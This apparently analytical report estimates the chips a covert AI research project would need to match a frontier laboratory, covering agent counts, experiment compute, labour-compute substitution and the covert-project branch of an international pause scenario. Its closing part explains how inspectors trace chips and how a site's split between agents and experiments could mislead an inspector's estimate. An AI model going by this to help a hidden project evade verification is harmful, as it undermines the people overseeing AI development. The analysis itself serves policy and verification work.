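Software and model improvements probably cut the hardware needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 8.5 a year, so the research that takes 560 GB200s in the base case in December 2026 would take between 65 and 190 a year later. The rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI has found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

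But a fixed amount of research may be the wrong target, because the staff of a frontier laboratory now work with agents of their own. The base case matches 1,000 researchers who have none. To match 1,000 researchers who do, the project must replace both the people and the agents that help them. At OpenAI's October rate of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, those people would have about 1,900 agents running at once:

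Agents = 2,000 + 1,900 = 3,900

Chips = 3,900 ÷ 5 ÷ 0.72 = about 1,080

| What the 1,000 researchers have | Agents the project needs | GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2,000 | 560 |
| OpenAI's rate in August 2026 | 3,000 | 840 |
| OpenAI's rate in October 2026 | 3,900 | 1,080 |
| Twice the October rate | 5,800 | 1,600 |
| Ten times the October rate | 21,000 | 5,800 |

This method assumes that all of the laboratory's agent runtime is useful. OpenAI expects research progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck.

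A second method starts from output. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, AI makes the staff about 1.7 times as productive, so the project needs the labour of 1,700 unaided researchers, or about 960 chips. If research has a parallelization exponent of 0.7, going 1.7 times as fast takes 2.2 times the labour, and the project needs 1,200 chips. With the same exponent, the ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9, give about 600 and 2,100 chips. Both methods suggest that agents have roughly doubled the number of chips needed to match a laboratory.

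Those counts still assume a model the size of Kimi K2.6. With 450 billion active parameters, 3,900 agents would need nearly 18,000 GB200s.

It is hard to predict from current growth how fast the standard will rise. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' usage, valued at list prices, is doubling about every month. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar pace in token counts, with the median researcher's use doubling about every five weeks.

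Hardware can't keep up with monthly doubling for long. Use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model grows only 3.4-fold a year. If models of a given ability also become 3 to 8.5 times as efficient each year, capacity grows about 10- to 29-fold. A company could exceed this rate for a time by moving chips from its customers to its researchers.

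If the laboratory's agent runtime grows tenfold by the end of 2027, a project that matched it with agents of 2026 ability would need 21,000 of them. After a year of efficiency gains, they would run on 690 to 1,900 GB200s, which is close to the number of chips the project needs now. If the laboratory's agents also become more capable, the project would need a newer model and would lose some or all of those gains. With no gains, it would need 5,800 chips.

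If an international agreement stopped research elsewhere, the project would only have to match what laboratories could do when the agreement began, rather than keep up with their progress. It would then need fewer chips as models became more efficient. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly than in recent years, since much of the recent improvement came from the kind of research that the agreement would stop.

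## The chips the agents' experiments need

The base case of about 560 GB200s runs enough agents to match a laboratory's labour, but that may not be enough to match its progress. A common argument is that a project with so few chips would fall far behind because it couldn't test its agents' ideas. This is true only if AI research needs a lot of compute for experiments, extra labour can't make up for a shortage of that compute, and the project can't learn the results from someone else.

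### What laboratories spend on experiments

The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of a laboratory's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that share at three companies. They took research spending from press reports for OpenAI and from stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. They then estimated how much it would have cost to rent the chips to train each released model.

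The last column of the table converts the rest of the spending to H100s rented all year at $2 an hour.

| Company | R&D compute spending in a year | Share for final training runs | Everything else | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion | 258,000 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million | 6,200 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million | 10,800 |

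Besides experiments, "everything else" includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release. Experiments also lose more chip time than final runs do to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. OpenAI's 258,000 H100s still equal about 103,000 GB200s in arithmetic speed, or 180 times the base-case fleet. Split among 1,000 researchers, they would come to about 260 H100s each. These figures are for 2024, and OpenAI has far more compute now.

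AI 2027 forecasts that in late 2027 the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments, 22% for synthetic data, 20% for training runs and only 6% to run its research agents. Dean keeps the agents' share at 6% because a larger share would produce plenty of research labour but leave too few chips to test the agents' ideas. Dean calls this part of the forecast a best guess. The forecast's starting point, which puts experiments at just 4% of OpenAI's 2024 compute and training runs at 40%, is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's estimate. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Dean's "training runs" can include large runs that never led to a release.

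A project that follows the leaders might need fewer experiments, because it can read their publications, train on their models' output, or concentrate on something once it learns that it is possible. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of followers' research compute. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are left out, so Denain and Wu treat the evidence as inconclusive. An agreement that stopped research elsewhere would eventually remove any such advantage.

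### Whether labour can replace compute

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The one most used in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Research effort = (*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*L* is labour and *K* is compute for experiments, both scaled to start at 1. The weight *a* sets how much labour matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

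When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*).

Suppose labour rises tenfold, compute stays fixed and the weights are equal. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5:

Research effort = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² = 4.3

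If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1:

Research effort = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) = 1.8

Another tenfold increase in labour would raise the first result to 30 and the second only to 1.98. With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the research effort.

A covert project has the opposite problem, with enough labour but too little compute. The next table assumes that the project matches the laboratory's labour but has only 1% of the laboratory's compute for experiments, which would be about 1,000 GB200s if the laboratory had as much as OpenAI did in 2024. The last column shows how much labour the project would need to match the laboratory's research effort with that compute.

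| σ | Research effort, as a share of the laboratory's | The same, if each experiment teaches ten times as much | Labour needed to match the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 43% | 3.6 times the laboratory's |
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2% | 18% | No amount is enough |

If σ is 2, the project could catch up by running about 2,000 chips' worth of agents instead of 560. If σ is 1, it would need 56,000 chips' worth. These figures leave out the parallelization penalty, which would raise both.

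Nobody knows the value of σ for AI research, and attempts to infer it from what companies buy have given contradictory answers. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If labour and compute were complements, companies should have spent a growing share of their research budgets on staff. They didn't, and a regression on data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek puts σ at about 2.6.

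But models grew over the same period, so an experiment close to the size of the largest models took more compute. Counting compute in experiments of that size, rather than in operations, changes the estimate of σ to −0.1. σ can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The data are also poor. Staff numbers include people outside research, and the regression assumes that every company keeps the same ratio of research compute to training compute.

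Trends in AI progress don't settle the matter either. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study METR's "time horizon", the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take people. It and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Given those steady rates, their model implies that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so slower growth in compute would slow progress too. But the model assumes that software alone can't produce runaway progress, so it can't be used to show that abundant AI labour would fail to produce it.

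### Smaller and better experiments

The two estimates of σ rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews on this question, from March 2024, with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which is 900 times the labour. In this scenario, compute kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies had their own chips.

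Most of the five said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Estimates of how much faster AI would progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a great deal of uncertainty. With equal weights, the formula above gives that range for values of σ between 0.5 and about 0.93, so even the most optimistic estimate implies that labour and compute are mild complements.

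They also saw several ways for agents to get more out of each chip. Agents could watch every run and stop the hopeless ones early. They could also catch subtle mistakes, including experiments built around a misguided question, and read the whole research literature before choosing what to test. One researcher thought the value of experiments follows a power law, so a few are worth far more than the rest, and choosing better would find more of them. Another doubted there was much to gain, because many people already choose well and noisy results limit how well anyone can choose.

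AI agents could help most with small experiments, because writing the code for these often costs more than running it. But small experiments can miss methods that work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on small models could have dropped it.

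The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own network, and those five were guessing about agents that didn't exist yet. OpenAI has since published some data from real use. Experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached the highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. The rise correlated with researchers' use of Codex.

This shows that researchers with agents run more experiments, but not that they need less compute, because OpenAI's compute also grew significantly and the company didn't publish the size of the experiments. If each researcher ran twice as many experiments on three times the compute, the average experiment would have used more compute than before. The number of experiments also doesn't measure what anyone learned from them. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks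 shrink.

An episode in August suggests that the company's researchers had more ideas than they had chips to test them on. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the decline, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

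Better experiments would help a covert project a great deal, as the middle column of the table above shows. With σ at 0.5, making each experiment ten times as informative raises the project's research effort from 2% of the laboratory's to 18%, assuming the laboratory makes no such improvement. If the laboratory used its own agents to improve its experiments just as much, the project would have only 10% of the laboratory's research effort. Better experiments therefore help most when a project is trying to reach a fixed level of ability, or when its rivals have stopped.

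### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) applies this reasoning to a covert effort. It describes a "Plan A" in which the United States and China restrict AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan has to work even if a country cheats, so *AI 2040* estimates how many chips a country could hide and how fast it could progress with them.

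Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, says that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of data centres. It also says that a covert project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

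In the branch of the scenario that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has less than that, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. One reader estimated that the covert project reaches superintelligence around 2044, although the pause begins only about a year before an open race would have reached it, and asked why one year of work should take well over ten. One author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

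The covert project has a two-hundredth of the research compute but takes only about 14 times as long. The formula with equal weights and σ at 1 happens to give the same factor, since √200 is about 14. The comparison is loose, because the covert project would also have less labour and could use some published ideas. Plan A makes all AI research public, but it holds back new algorithms and lets capabilities grow mainly through more compute, so a covert project would have less to copy.

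Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this underestimated the danger from algorithms. If someone discovered a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, a shortage of chips would no longer hold back a covert project. Another reader answered that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source. The plan's authors had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Romeo Dean worked on both the plan and AI 2027's compute forecast, so the two are not independent evidence that experiments will be the bottleneck.

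If the analysis is roughly right, it is bad news for a small project. Its 500,000 H100-equivalents are nearly 350 times the base-case fleet.

### Adding experiments to the count

The number of chips for experiments depends on whether the project wants a workable balance or the laboratory's pace. For a workable balance, three rough guides give similar answers:

| Basis | Experiment chips for each agent chip | Total chips, with 576 for agents |
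|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, early to late 2027 | 2.3–5.8 | 1,900–3,900 |
| METR's NanoGPT runs, by cost | 2.3–9 | 1,900–5,800 |
| MiniMax and Z.ai, everything but final runs | 4.3–7.5 | 3,100–4,900 |

The NanoGPT row follows from METR's finding that experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, even though the model trains in under two minutes. A total of 2,000 to 6,000 GB200s therefore seems reasonable for a project whose agents test their ideas on small and medium-sized models.

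Matching a laboratory's pace takes far more chips. Even to progress half as fast with the same amount of labour, the project would need 17% of the laboratory's experiment compute if σ is 2, and 33% if σ is 0.5, assuming equal weights on labour and compute. Based on OpenAI's 2024 spending, that is 18,000 to 34,000 GB200s, depending on which side is right about substitution. If σ is 1, lowering the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the share from 25% to 10%, which is about 10,000 chips.

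Some research needs few chips beyond those that run the agents. Forethought's interviewees mentioned prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a model that turns it into an agent) as examples. Developing faster software for serving models also needs few extra chips, because the agents can test it on the chips they already use.

For other research, an inspector who assumed that every chip at a site ran agents would overestimate the agents' labour. If a project split 576 GB200s between agents and experiments in AI 2027's late-2027 ratio of 6 to 35, only about 84 would run agents. At the base-case rates, those chips would support about 300 agents, which would do the work of 150 researchers instead of the 1,000 the inspector would estimate.
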